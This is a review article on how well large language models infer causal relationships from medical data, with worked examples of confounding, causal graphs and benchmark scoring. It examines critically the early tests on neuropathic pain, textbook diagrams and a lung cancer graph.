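# Large language models inferring causal relationships from clinical and biomedical data: the evidence and its reliability

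## Causal claims in medicine and the ways a language model can produce them

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions written in ordinary language. Over the past few years, researchers have asked these models causal questions from medicine, including whether one condition leads to another, which variables in a patient's record affect the others, and whether a drug prevents deaths or caused a rash. Answering such questions takes more than prediction. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines a cause as something that, when it changes, changes an outcome. In one of its examples, yellow fingertips may help to predict gum disease because smokers have them, but cleaning the fingers would not prevent the disease. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what will happen if the patient takes it,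 and a good predictor may not help with that.

### Association and cause

Take 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 of them severely ill and 500 mildly ill. Doctors treat 400 of the severely ill and only 100 of the mildly ill, with these results:

| Patients | Deaths among the treated | Deaths among the untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | −10 points |
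| Mildly ill | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | −10 points |
| All | 170 of 500 (34%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | +8 points |

Treatment lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in each group, yet in the bottom row treated patients die more often than untreated ones. The arithmetic is correct, but four in five treated patients were severely ill, compared with one in five untreated patients, so the bottom row mostly compares very sick people with less sick ones.

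Severity is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. An analyst can remove its influence by holding the mix of patients fixed. If all 1,000 received the treatment, 40% of the severely ill and 10% of the mildly ill would die, for a total of 250 deaths, or 25%. If nobody received it, 350 would die, or 35%. This 10-point difference is the average treatment effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between treating everyone in a group and treating no one. The calculation assumes that, among equally sick patients, the doctors' choice of whom to treat was unrelated to the patients' chances of survival with or without treatment, and nobody can check this assumption from the table.

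The same reversal occurs in real data. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Madelyn Glymour, 2026) discusses a 1986 comparison of two ways to remove kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones, and a less invasive procedure cleared 86.7%. For large stones, the rates were 73.0% and 68.8%. With all patients pooled, the less invasive procedure had the higher success rate, 82.6% to 78.0%, because doctors had tended to use it on smaller stones, which were easier to clear.

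Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. It is a particular hazard in intensive care, where severity of illness often determines which treatment a patient receives, as *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* explains. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives two examples from drug safety. Antidepressants can look like a cause of suicidal thoughts because severe depression prompts the prescription, and insulin can look like a cause of heart attacks because doctors often start it late in diabetes, when the risk is already high. Adjusting for severity requires data on it, but *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists severity among the information that may be incomplete in routine records.

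### Causal graphs and the price of a missing arrow

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. It is also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG) because its arrows, or edges, never form a loop. The example needs three edges: severity → treatment, severity → death and treatment → death. Treatment and death are therefore connected by the direct arrow and by a path that runs backwards from treatment to severity and then forwards to death. Epidemiologists call the second connection a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. It carries association but no effect of the treatment. Under the backdoor criterion, the analyst adjusts for variables that block every backdoor path and does not adjust for anything the treatment affects.

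Suppose someone draws this graph but forgets the arrow from severity to treatment. The graph then has no backdoor path, so the criterion requires no adjustment. The analyst compares death rates of 34% and 26% and reports that the treatment raises deaths by 8 percentage points, when it actually lowers them. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, stress that leaving an arrow out is as much an assumption as putting one in. An unnecessary arrow often does less harm, but Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, warn that adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment can amplify the bias from an unmeasured confounder.

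Adjusting for severity can also be a mistake. If the severity column in the same 1,000 rows instead recorded how ill each patient was three days *after* the decision to treat, the treatment may have made people sicker. The pooled figure of 8 points more deaths would then be the right answer, provided nothing else confounded it. Pearce and Lawlor discuss a textbook example in which identical numbers appear twice, with the column labelled once as gender and once as blood pressure after treatment. The correct analysis depends on which label applies, and no statistical method can establish that.

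A mediator is a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome, and adjusting for it hides part of the treatment's effect. Cholesterol is a mediator when exercise prevents heart attacks by lowering it. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it, or studying only people who have it, creates an association between its causes even if there was none. Colliders are easy to miss because the selection often happens before the analysis starts. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) raised this problem for datasets of people tested for or hospitalised with the virus. Early in the pandemic, health workers and people with severe disease were both more likely to be tested, so working in health care appeared to protect against severe disease among those tested, as Madelyn Glymour recounts.

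### What patient data can reveal about the arrows

Causal discovery means trying to work out a causal graph from data, usually with a statistical algorithm. The standard algorithm is PC, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains it with four variables, which might stand for an inherited variant (X), an infection (Y), inflammation (Z) and fever (W). In the true graph, X and Y each cause Z, and Z causes W.

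The algorithm starts by joining every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which gives six edges. It then tests each pair for statistical independence and removes the X–Y edge because the variant and the infection are independent. Next, it repeats the tests while holding one other variable fixed. Among patients with equal inflammation, neither the variant nor the infection is still associated with fever, so it also removes X–W and Y–W. The algorithm would continue by holding pairs of variables fixed, then triples, but here it removes no more edges, leaving X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W.

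It then orients the edges. X and Y are both connected to Z but not to each other, and they were independent without holding Z fixed. This pattern identifies Z as a collider, so the edges become X → Z ← Y. If W also pointed into Z, the variant and fever would have been independent from the start, but they were not, so the last edge must be Z → W.

The procedure is guaranteed to succeed only with unlimited data and correct independence tests. It also assumes that no effects happen to cancel out and, more seriously for medicine, that no two variables share an unmeasured common cause. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes but may leave the ends of an edge undetermined.

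Even when every assumption holds, some arrows stay out of reach. Of 100 patients, let 40 have both insomnia and depression, 10 insomnia only, 10 depression only and 40 neither. Perhaps insomnia causes depression: half the patients sleep badly, and depression follows in 80% of them and in 20% of the others. Perhaps depression causes insomnia, with the same percentages the other way round. Both accounts reproduce the table exactly, because any joint distribution factors in either order:

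P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Observing a million more patients would not show whether insomnia causes depression or depression causes insomnia, but an experiment would. Curing everyone's insomnia would lower the rate of depression from 50% to 20% if insomnia is the cause, and leave it at 50% if insomnia is the effect.

Causal graphs are equivalent if they have different arrows but imply the same independences. *MRPC*, a paper on software for causal graphs, gives a three-variable example: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology* (Joffe, Gambhir and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point with a similar trio of graphs, whose causal meanings have little in common. Some newer methods can choose between equivalent graphs by making a further assumption, such as that each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise of a particular kind.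 The extra arrows are then as reliable as that assumption.

The severity example is a hard case for the PC algorithm. Severity, treatment and death are all associated with one another, and each pair stays associated when the third variable is held fixed. The algorithm therefore removes no edges and finds no colliders, and it outputs a triangle with no arrowheads, which is compatible with six different causal graphs. Knowing that death comes last rules out all but two. In one, severity is a confounder and the treatment saves lives, while in the other severity is a mediator and the treatment kills. Choosing between them requires knowing when severity was measured, which is the sort of background fact a language model might supply.

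### Three levels of causal question

A correct graph still leaves some causal questions unanswered. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The death rate among treated patients is an association, and the table gives it directly as 34%. The death rate if doctors treated everyone concerns an intervention, which Pearl marks with a "do", as in P(death | do(treatment)). Calculating that rate, 25%, requires the graph as well as the table.

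A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to a particular patient had something been different. If a severely ill woman received a treatment and died, even a perfect trial could not show whether she would have lived without it. The trial might find that 40% of severely ill patients die with treatment and 50% without, but two very different situations would produce those rates. Among 100 patients, 40 might die either way, 10 might die only if untreated, and 50 might live either way. The treatment then harms nobody, and she would have died regardless. Alternatively, 40 might die only if treated, 50 might die only if untreated, and 10 might live either way, in which case the treatment killed her. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the general rule that a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

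A survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), finds that most work on language models and causality has concerned causal relations expressed in language, with few benchmarks for interventions and counterfactuals. *METER* (2026), a benchmark that covers all three levels, found that scores dropped by 15.78% on intervention questions and by 26.27% on counterfactual ones. Those questions concern situations described in a text, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can reason within a description, not that anyone can know what would have happened to the woman in the example.

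### Four routes to a causal claim

Studies that credit language models with finding causes have tested them on at least four different tasks: recalling a relation from the names of the variables, extracting a relation stated in a text, inferring a relation from patient data, and estimating the size of an effect. Papers often group these under a heading such as "causal reasoning", although success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

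To produce a causal claim by recall, a model needs only the names of the variables. *Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, by Wan, Lu and colleagues, gives the typical example of prompting a model to say whether smoking is more likely to cause lung cancer or lung cancer to cause smoking. The early medical tests took this form. A correct answer shows that the training text contained the relation, or enough information to guess it. Recall can be useful because the order of events in a clinic is common knowledge in medical writing but often missing from a spreadsheet. However, the model has examined no patients, so it adds no evidence to the literature it draws on and will probably repeat any error that recurs in it. Recall also doesn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar material. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports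 that performance drops sharply when a test prevents models from relying on memorised patterns.

In extraction, a model identifies the causal relations that a passage, such as an abstract or a clinical note, asserts. Whether those relations are real depends on the evidence behind the passage. Deciding what a passage asserts takes judgement. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026), annotators counted "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose." as causal, although it has no causal word. They counted a sentence reporting that scientists believe X causes Y as non-causal, because it reports a belief. Under these rules, the best of 13 open models averaged 49.57% at detecting causal statements. All 13 were well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Some of the errors may reflect the strictness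 of the rules more than a failure to understand the sentence.

Inferring a causal relation from patient data is causal discovery, so the limits described earlier apply. Observational data can at best narrow the possible causal graphs to a set of equivalent ones, whether a person or a program does the inferring. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test of this reasoning. The model reads which abstract variables correlate and which are independent, then judges whether a causal hypothesis holds in every equivalent graph. Because the variables are abstract, the model can't rely on recalled medical facts. The test also presents the independences as certain, whereas a hospital dataset yields only estimates of them. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply the logic, but not how well it would handle, say,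 300 incomplete patient records.

When a model sees both the variable names and the data, its answer may come from either. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma, Spirtes and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a model should never supply edges or directions to a discovery algorithm. A relation in the finished graph might reflect the dataset, the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism, and these sources are hard to separate afterwards. This position is strict, because human experts also supply edges and directions from outside the data, and epidemiology depends on their doing so. Zheng and colleagues do let a user adopt a model's suggestion as an explicit assumption, but they object to suggestions that are added without disclosure and later treated as findings.

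Estimating the size of an effect comes closest to what a treatment decision needs, and it depends on getting the earlier steps right. The analyst must choose a valid comparison and then compute the effect. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scored these two steps separately on 174 questions, most of them from political science papers and textbooks. The model tested named the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got the whole design right, including which variables to adjust for, in only 38%.

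Language models do the computation badly without software. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an analysis plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file, but no way to run code. Its estimates on ten synthetic datasets did not correlate with the true effects. With a fixed set of statistical tools and checks, the same model recovered the true effect in nine of the ten. To test for memorisation, in which a model reproduces an answer from its training text, the researchers took a famous job-training experiment with a published effect of $1,794, disguised the data and shifted the true effect up or down. The model's estimates moved with the shift instead of staying at the published figure. The data were not medical, but the same test would work on any well-known trial. Such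 a workflow cannot establish that the analyst measured every confounder. If the severity column were missing from the data on the 1,000 patients, even flawless software would return an increase of 8 points with a plausible-looking confidence interval.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers score a model by comparing its claims with a reference answer, which may be an expert's graph, an annotated text, an experiment or a trial result. Suppose the reference graph has 10 edges and the model claims 8, of which 6 are right. Precision is the share of claimed edges that are right, 6 of 8 or 75%. Recall is the share of true edges that the model found, 6 of 10 or 60%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

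Results on Corr2Cause, tabulated in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), show why a single measure is not enough. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, reached a recall of 97% by accepting nearly every hypothesis, but its precision was 16% and its F1 27%. Accuracy can also mislead because only about 15% of the hypotheses are true, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time without identifying any true hypotheses. GPT-4 had an F1 of 29%, not far above the 20% for random answers. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 66% with the steps of the PC algorithm in one prompt and 84% with those steps split over four prompts. A year later, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reported that an external search procedure built around a model with no special training performed as well as a model trained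 on questions of this kind, whose F1 it gives as 92%. These systems now perform well above the near-random results of 2023, although part of the method in the later ones came from outside the model.

Some studies have the model score each candidate relation instead of answering yes or no. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true relation scores above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two true relations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true relation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Even when AUROC is high, the top-ranked relations can be mostly false. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are true and each outranks the same 95% of the false ones, AUROC is 0.95, but about 50 false relations rank above all ten true ones.

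All these measures weight every edge equally, although some edges matter more than others to treatment decisions. If the graph of the 1,000 patients lacked its arrow from severity to treatment, both remaining edges would still be right, so precision would be 100%, recall 67% and F1 80%. But an analyst who trusted that graph would withhold a treatment that prevents one death in every ten patients.

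## Early tests: neuropathic pain and simple medical diagrams

The first medical tests of recall covered relations that doctors already regarded as settled, and researchers compared each answer with a published causal graph. Small studies of nerve pain and textbook diagrams gave mixed results. A broader set of tests in 2023 then led to the much more optimistic view that models could beat statistical algorithms without using any data.

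### One hundred questions about nerve pain

Neuropathic pain comes from disease or injury of the nervous system. *Neuropathic Pain Diagnosis Simulator for Causal Discovery Algorithm Evaluation* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a causal graph of it, with 222 variables and 770 arrows, so that researchers can test causal discovery algorithms against a known answer. The arrows run through three layers, from injuries between vertebrae to damage in the nerves that leave the spine there (radiculopathy) to symptoms in the parts of the body those nerves serve. For example, an injury between the fourth and fifth neck vertebrae damages the left and right C5 nerves, and damage to the left C5 nerve causes pain in the left shoulder. The letter in a nerve's name gives its region of the spine, with C for the neck, T for the chest, L for the lower back and S for the base of the spine.

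Tu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Causal-Discovery Performance of ChatGPT in the context of Neuropathic Pain Diagnosis*, took 50 pairs that had an arrow in this graph and 50 that did not. They gave ChatGPT each pair as a statement to mark true or false. ChatGPT accepted six of the true pairs and none of the false ones, so its precision was 100%, its recall 12% and its F1 21%. It got 56 of the 100 questions right, six more than a program that always answered "false" would have.

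The perfect precision might not hold across the full graph. No false alarms in 50 questions is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a false alarm rate of up to about 6%. The sample also contained as many true pairs as false ones, whereas only 770 of the 49,062 possible arrows between 222 variables are in the graph. At a 6% false alarm rate and 12% recall, a model that answered every question would draw about 2,900 false arrows and 92 true ones. Nobody is likely to ask that many questions, however. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) left pair-by-pair questions out of its test on this graph because they were impractical at that size.

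ChatGPT's answers also changed from day to day. Tu, Ma and Zhang list 18 true pairs that they asked about twice, of which ChatGPT accepted five on the first day and none on the second. They thought an update to the model might explain the change. Their main result used the earlier answers where available, so five of its six correct answers appear to be ones that ChatGPT later reversed. With the later answers, recall would have been 2%. Researchers have since examined repeatability in cases closer to a clinical decision, including HIV treatment.

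Some of the missed pairs may be due more to the questions than to the model. The variable names were in Swedish and the rest of each question was in English, so ChatGPT had to judge statements such as "L T12 Radikulopati causes L Nedre bukbesvär" (lower abdominal trouble). The researchers acknowledge that this may have added to the misses. In one of their examples, ChatGPT accepted shoulder discomfort as an effect but rejected discomfort around the "key bone", a literal translation of *nyckelben* (Swedish for collarbone) that is not an English name for any bone. The researchers take these answers as a failure to understand the body. In a more convincing example, ChatGPT denied that damage to the T12 nerve could cause lower abdominal discomfort and named only the lower back, hip and leg, although the nerve also serves part of the lower abdomen.

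### True pairs that cross the body

In six of the 18 pairs that the researchers asked about twice, the nerve is on one side of the body and the symptom on the other. The reference answer for all six is "true":

| Damaged nerve | Symptom | ChatGPT, first day | ChatGPT, second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left L4 | Right hip-crest trouble | False | False |
| Right L1 | Left groin trouble | False | False |
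| Right C6 | Left outer-arm trouble | True | False |
| Left C6 | Right hand trouble | True | False |
| Left C5 | Trouble between the shoulder blades, right side | False | False |
| Right L5 | Headache at the back of the head, left side | False | False |

These labels conflict with the list of relations behind the graph. In the 2019 paper, Tu and colleagues note that a damaged nerve and the symptom it causes are on the same side, but they also write that the simulator does not require the sides to match and that a connection from the left C5 nerve to right neck pain is possible. That might account for five of the rows. It does not account for the last one, because the L5 nerve leaves the lower back and serves the leg and foot, and the list gives C3, in the neck, as the only cause of headache at the back of the head. ChatGPT rejected the L5 pair on both days and lost a point for it.

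Most of the other rows have a plausible explanation. A single spinal injury in the graph damages both the left and right nerves at its level, so patients with damage to the left C6 nerve will often have trouble in the right hand too. The injury is a confounder, and treating the left nerve would not help the right hand. If the sampling picked up such pairs, the reference answer counted associations as causes, which is the mistake the test was supposed to detect.

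If the six pairs are false and the other labels are right, ChatGPT found four of 44 true pairs and raised two false alarms. Its recall, already low, falls slightly from 12% to 9%, but its precision falls from 100% to 67%. More of the labels may also be wrong, since these six came from only 18 pairs.

The graph has other faults as a reference answer. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (2024) reports that several of its relations do not hold when the original data are analysed with FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. Some of the published English names also look like mistranslations. The 2019 list includes obesity, fainting and "thumbs up" among the effects of damaged nerves, so a model would be marked wrong for denying that a damaged nerve in the lower back causes obesity.

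### Four small diagrams and the opinion of "Big Pharma"

*Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?* (Long, Schuster and Piché, 2023) tested GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on four graphs of well-known medical relations called Alcohol, Cancer, Diabetes and Obesity. For every ordered pair of variables, GPT-3 scored one statement implying an arrow and another implying no arrow, and the researchers took the higher-scoring statement as its answer. Accuracy was the share of these answers that matched the graph.

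The researchers then varied the wording of the basic statement, "X increases the risk of developing Y", by starting it with "According to medical doctors", "According to medical studies" or "According to Big Pharma". These phrases changed the answers considerably, even though they don't affect whether X causes Y.

The paper compares the results with 50%, which it calls random guessing. A better comparison is a program that always answers "no arrow", whose score depends on how many arrows each graph contains. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reuses the four graphs and reports three arrows out of six possible in the alcohol graph and five out of 12 in each of the others.

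| Graph | No authority | "Big Pharma" | Doctors | Studies | Always "no arrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 33% | 50% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| Cancer | 75% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Diabetes | 67% | 50% | 33% | 42% | 58% |
| Obesity | 75% | 58% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| All 42 questions | 67% | 55% | 71% | 71% | 57% |

The prompt that cited doctors scored perfectly on the Cancer graph but well below "no arrow" on the Diabetes graph. Across all the graphs, the prompts that cited doctors or studies each produced 30 correct answers out of 42, compared with 23 for the "Big Pharma" prompt and 24 for a program with no medical knowledge.

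Long and colleagues call the results encouraging because every graph had at least one wording that scored well above 50%. But they could identify the best wording only because they already had the right answers. Someone drawing a new graph would not know whether to cite doctors, since the Cancer result suggests that it helps and the Diabetes result suggests that it doesn't. For Diabetes, even the best wording got only one more question right than always answering "no arrow" would have.

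The choice of verb also affected accuracy. With "causes", GPT-3 scored 58% on all three larger graphs, the same as "no arrow", and 33% on Alcohol. With "increases the likelihood", it scored 42% on both Diabetes and Obesity, while with "increases the risk" it scored 67% on Diabetes and 75% on Obesity. Changing the names of variables had less effect. "Excessive alcohol consumption" scored higher than "alcohol" with one verb, and "smoking 100 cigarettes a day" scored lower than "cigarette smoking", but each difference comes from a single answer, which moves the score by 8 or 17 percentage points on graphs this small. A single answer also accounts for the gap in an unexplained discrepancy in the paper, where "alcohol" with "increases the risk" scores 33% in two comparisons and 50% in a third.

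The design makes it hard to tell what knowledge a high score reflects. An arrow joins every pair of variables in the Alcohol graph, and all but one pair in each of the other graphs. A program given only the order in which the variables occur could draw an arrow from each one to every later one. It would answer all six Alcohol questions correctly, and 11 of 12 on each of the other graphs, without any information about which relations are real. The statements also don't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. If smoking raises the risk of death only by causing lung cancer, a model should label the statement that smoking raises the risk of death as true, even though the correct graph has no arrow from smoking to death.

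Later models did much better than GPT-3 on the same graphs. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o three worked examples, asked for step-by-step explanations and took the majority of ten answers. Both models reproduced the Alcohol graph exactly. On the other three graphs, their F1 was between 80% and 100%, compared with 59% for drawing every possible arrow. However, the prompts had changed along with the models, and the graphs had been in print long enough to appear in the training text. On Diabetes and Obesity, GPT-4o found all five arrows and added one false one, the same score a program would get using only the order of the variables. GPT-4o's F1 was 57% on a 12-variable graph about Arctic sea ice and 34% on a 27-variable graph about car insurance.

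### Does wording still matter?

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and later studies disagree about how much of its sensitivity to wording persists in newer models. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models performed almost the same on original and paraphrased scientific sentences. But several of those models were small and old, and some spread their probability almost evenly over the possible answers, so they may have been guessing, which would make them do equally badly on both versions.

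*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared models' answers to differently framed versions of the same causal question. The answers were reasonably consistent when the proposed cause and effect were in the right order. When the researchers reversed the pair, making the causal claim false, disagreement between versions rose to between 0.25 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the study was about climate, it suggests that wording matters most when asking about false causal links, which anyone building a medical causal graph must do many times.

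Models also generally did better on texts with explicit causal words than on texts that only implied a relation, according to *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025). *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) complicates this result. It applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to a version of the open model Qwen. The probe identified the direction that the evidence supported even after the researchers removed the causal verbs, and adding "a causes b" against the evidence did not mislead it. The paper's main finding is that models can encode a causal direction that their yes/no answers fail to express. If that holds for medical questions, a model may answer "false" even when it has the relevant information, so true-or-false tests like the one on nerve pain may understate what a model has learned.

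A model's answer should change when the wording describes different circumstances. Feng and colleagues give the example of rain, which causes flooding in a city with poor drainage during a monsoon, but perhaps not during a light shower in a city with good drains. They asked models about the same relations with no scenario, with one that favoured the relation and with one that counted against it. In one set of relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" 69% of the time without a scenario, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one. Medical relations also depend on circumstances, such as dose, age and other illnesses. A useful model would respond to those details and ignore whether the sentence begins with "According to Big Pharma". Neither of the early medical tests could show whether a model did both.

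### The case for optimism

Researchers most often cite *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) for the optimistic view. In it, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a wide range of causal tasks. According to *Causal Inference with Large Language Model*, a 2024 survey, both models, given only the names of variables, beat the best existing methods on a standard collection of cause-effect pairs and on 100 pairs from the neuropathic pain graph. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024) quotes the 2023 paper's conclusion that algorithms based on these models "outperform state-of-the-art causal algorithms in graph discovery and counterfactual inference".

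Statistical algorithms need a large dataset and often leave arrows undirected, as the insomnia and depression example in the first section showed. The language models attracted attention because they needed no data, gave every arrow a direction and apparently performed better. They were also tested on tasks other than drawing graphs. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* that the models were accurate on counterfactual questions and at identifying necessary and sufficient causes, but did poorly when they had to judge whether someone's behaviour was normal. GPT-4 could also make obvious mistakes. When asked what would have happened if a person had walked on a bed instead of on the street, it answered that the person would be late.

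According to Jiao and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues argue that a model can help with the parts of a causal analysis that used to require a person, because it can draw on the meaning of variable names and on background knowledge that a dataset does not contain. This holds whether or not the model reasons about causes in any deeper sense. Kıcıman and colleagues did not claim that models should replace the older methods.

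Their success on nerve pain seems to contradict the 12% recall that Tu, Ma and Zhang found shortly before on the same graph. GPT-4 was a stronger model than the first version of ChatGPT, but the questions may also have been easier. Feng and colleagues describe the questions Kıcıman and colleagues used as a choice between options. If the model only had to choose which of two variables causes the other, the task was simple, because the graph's arrows always lead from injuries to nerves and from nerves to symptoms. A model could get every direction right without knowing which nerve serves the hand. The true-or-false test required knowledge of anatomy, because the model had to decide whether the C6 nerve causes trouble in the hand or the foot.

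The statistical algorithms were also weak baselines on this graph. In 2019, Tu and colleagues ran them on the records of 141 real patients, and the PC algorithm reached an F1 of 4%. With 16,384 simulated patients, it reached 19%, and GES, an algorithm that searches for the graph that best fits the data overall, reached 33%. Most of the diagnoses were rare, so even a large dataset contained few patients with any particular one. A language model that beats these scores shows that medical text contains a lot of information about which nerve causes which symptom, but not that the model is better than the algorithms at learning from patient data.

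*Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) interprets the 2023 results more narrowly, as evidence that a single prompt can produce an accurate graph only if the graph has no more than five variables and the subject is well understood. Larger graphs may need a different procedure, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the original tests with it.

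### Useful recall and causal discovery

The main objection to the optimistic view is that the models already had the answers. Zečević and colleagues (2023) called them "causal parrots". As Jiao and colleagues summarise the argument, language models learn from text rather than from measurements of the world, and they answer some causal questions correctly because that text already states the causal facts. Kıcıman and colleagues had looked for memorisation themselves, and Feng and colleagues report that GPT-4, given part of a data table from the collection of cause-effect pairs, could reproduce 61% of the rest. This means that the test was not new to the model, though it does not prove that the model remembered which variable was the cause.

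Feng and colleagues directly tested the link between training text and answers using OLMo, an open model whose training text is searchable. That text contained 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. Across many relations, the model was more accurate on those that appeared more often. This correlation could have been confounded, since people write more about obvious relations, which may be easier to guess. So the researchers invented 100 relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into documents up to 1,000 times each and trained the model further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions, so repetition was enough to make the model assert invented causal relations. When the researchers also inserted the reversed relations, the model's confidence in the original ones fell.

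In medicine, a model's confidence in a claim may therefore partly reflect how often people have made it, which is a poor guide to its truth when a popular belief is wrong or a finding is new.

Recalled knowledge can still save a researcher a lot of work. Long and colleagues point out that experts are expensive to consult and sometimes leave confounders out of their graphs. A model can help by suggesting one they forgot, even if it learned of the relation from a review article. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) also argue that recall is useful, because most studies combine familiar variables with new ones and a model that has only memorised facts can fill in the arrows between the familiar ones. Their co-author Amit Sharma also contributed to the 2023 work by Kıcıman and colleagues, but the newer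 paper challenges the view that models alone can outperform statistical methods, partly because the team found that GPT-4 had memorised some of the standard test graphs.

Newer models seem to be good at this sort of recall. *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling* (2026) includes a test of eight associations among people who inject drugs, such as the one between sharing equipment and hepatitis C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2 gave the expected direction for all eight, and GPT-OSS-120B for seven. Six of the eight associations were positive, so always answering "increases" would have been right six times. The test also covered associations, not causes, so it cannot show whether the models could tell which associations would remain after adjusting for a confounder.

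For a researcher drawing a causal graph, high recall with some false alarms is usually better than high precision with low recall. An expert can strike out a wrong suggestion but may never notice a missing one, and a missing arrow can reverse the estimated effect of a treatment. On nerve pain, ChatGPT had high precision but low recall. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* describes it as good at finding true positives, but a researcher who relied on it would have missed 44 of the 50 relations.

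Discovery, by contrast, requires evidence for a relation that nobody has yet established. Tu, Ma and Zhang made this distinction in their paper and warned against treating ChatGPT's causal claims as discoveries. A test built from settled medical knowledge cannot measure discovery, because a correct answer only repeats what the people who wrote the test already knew. The PC algorithm scored poorly on the pain graph, but it worked from patient records and would have scored better with more of them. If doctors had been wrong about which nerve serves the hand, those records could have revealed the mistake, while a model that recalled the textbook correctly would have repeated it and been marked correct.

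## A lung cancer graph drawn by GPT-4 and scored on 326 patients

The tests on nerve pain and textbook diagrams compared a model's answers with an existing causal graph. Most diseases have no agreed graph, so in *Applying Large Language Models for Causal Structure Learning in Non Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Naik, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 draw one and measured how well it fitted the records of 326 patients. Non-small-cell lung cancer accounts for about 85% of lung cancers. Most of the team worked at dātma, a health data company, and the records came from Providence, an American hospital group.

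The team concluded that language models "can accurately predict the directionality of edges in causal graphs" and do so better than existing methods. Their evidence is that GPT-4's graphs did far better on a statistical score called BDeu than those of two causal discovery algorithms.

### Where the arrows came from

The graph's 18 variables are age, sex, smoking, cancer stage, treatment, survival in months, three symptoms (shortness of breath, chest pain and weight loss) and the mutation status of nine genes. Stage runs from I, a small local tumour, to IV, a cancer that has spread to other parts of the body.

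At first the researchers asked GPT-4 about one pair of variables at a time, with questions such as "Does age effect survival analysis for NSCLC", and converted each written answer to yes or no. Eighteen variables form 153 pairs, and the researchers report 153 prompts. But an arrow can run in either direction between two variables, so there were 306 possible arrows. With one question per pair, whoever wrote the question chose the arrow's direction, and GPT-4's answer mostly determined whether that arrow was included.

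GPT-4 accepted many of the proposed effects. In the resulting graph, every variable except chest pain points directly at survival, giving it 16 direct causes. Part of the reason is that the questions asked whether one variable affects another, not whether it does so directly, which was also a problem in the GPT-3 tests. The researchers also interpreted the answers generously. When GPT-4 replied that some studies had linked certain subtypes of KRAS mutation to survival, they recorded an arrow from KRAS to survival.

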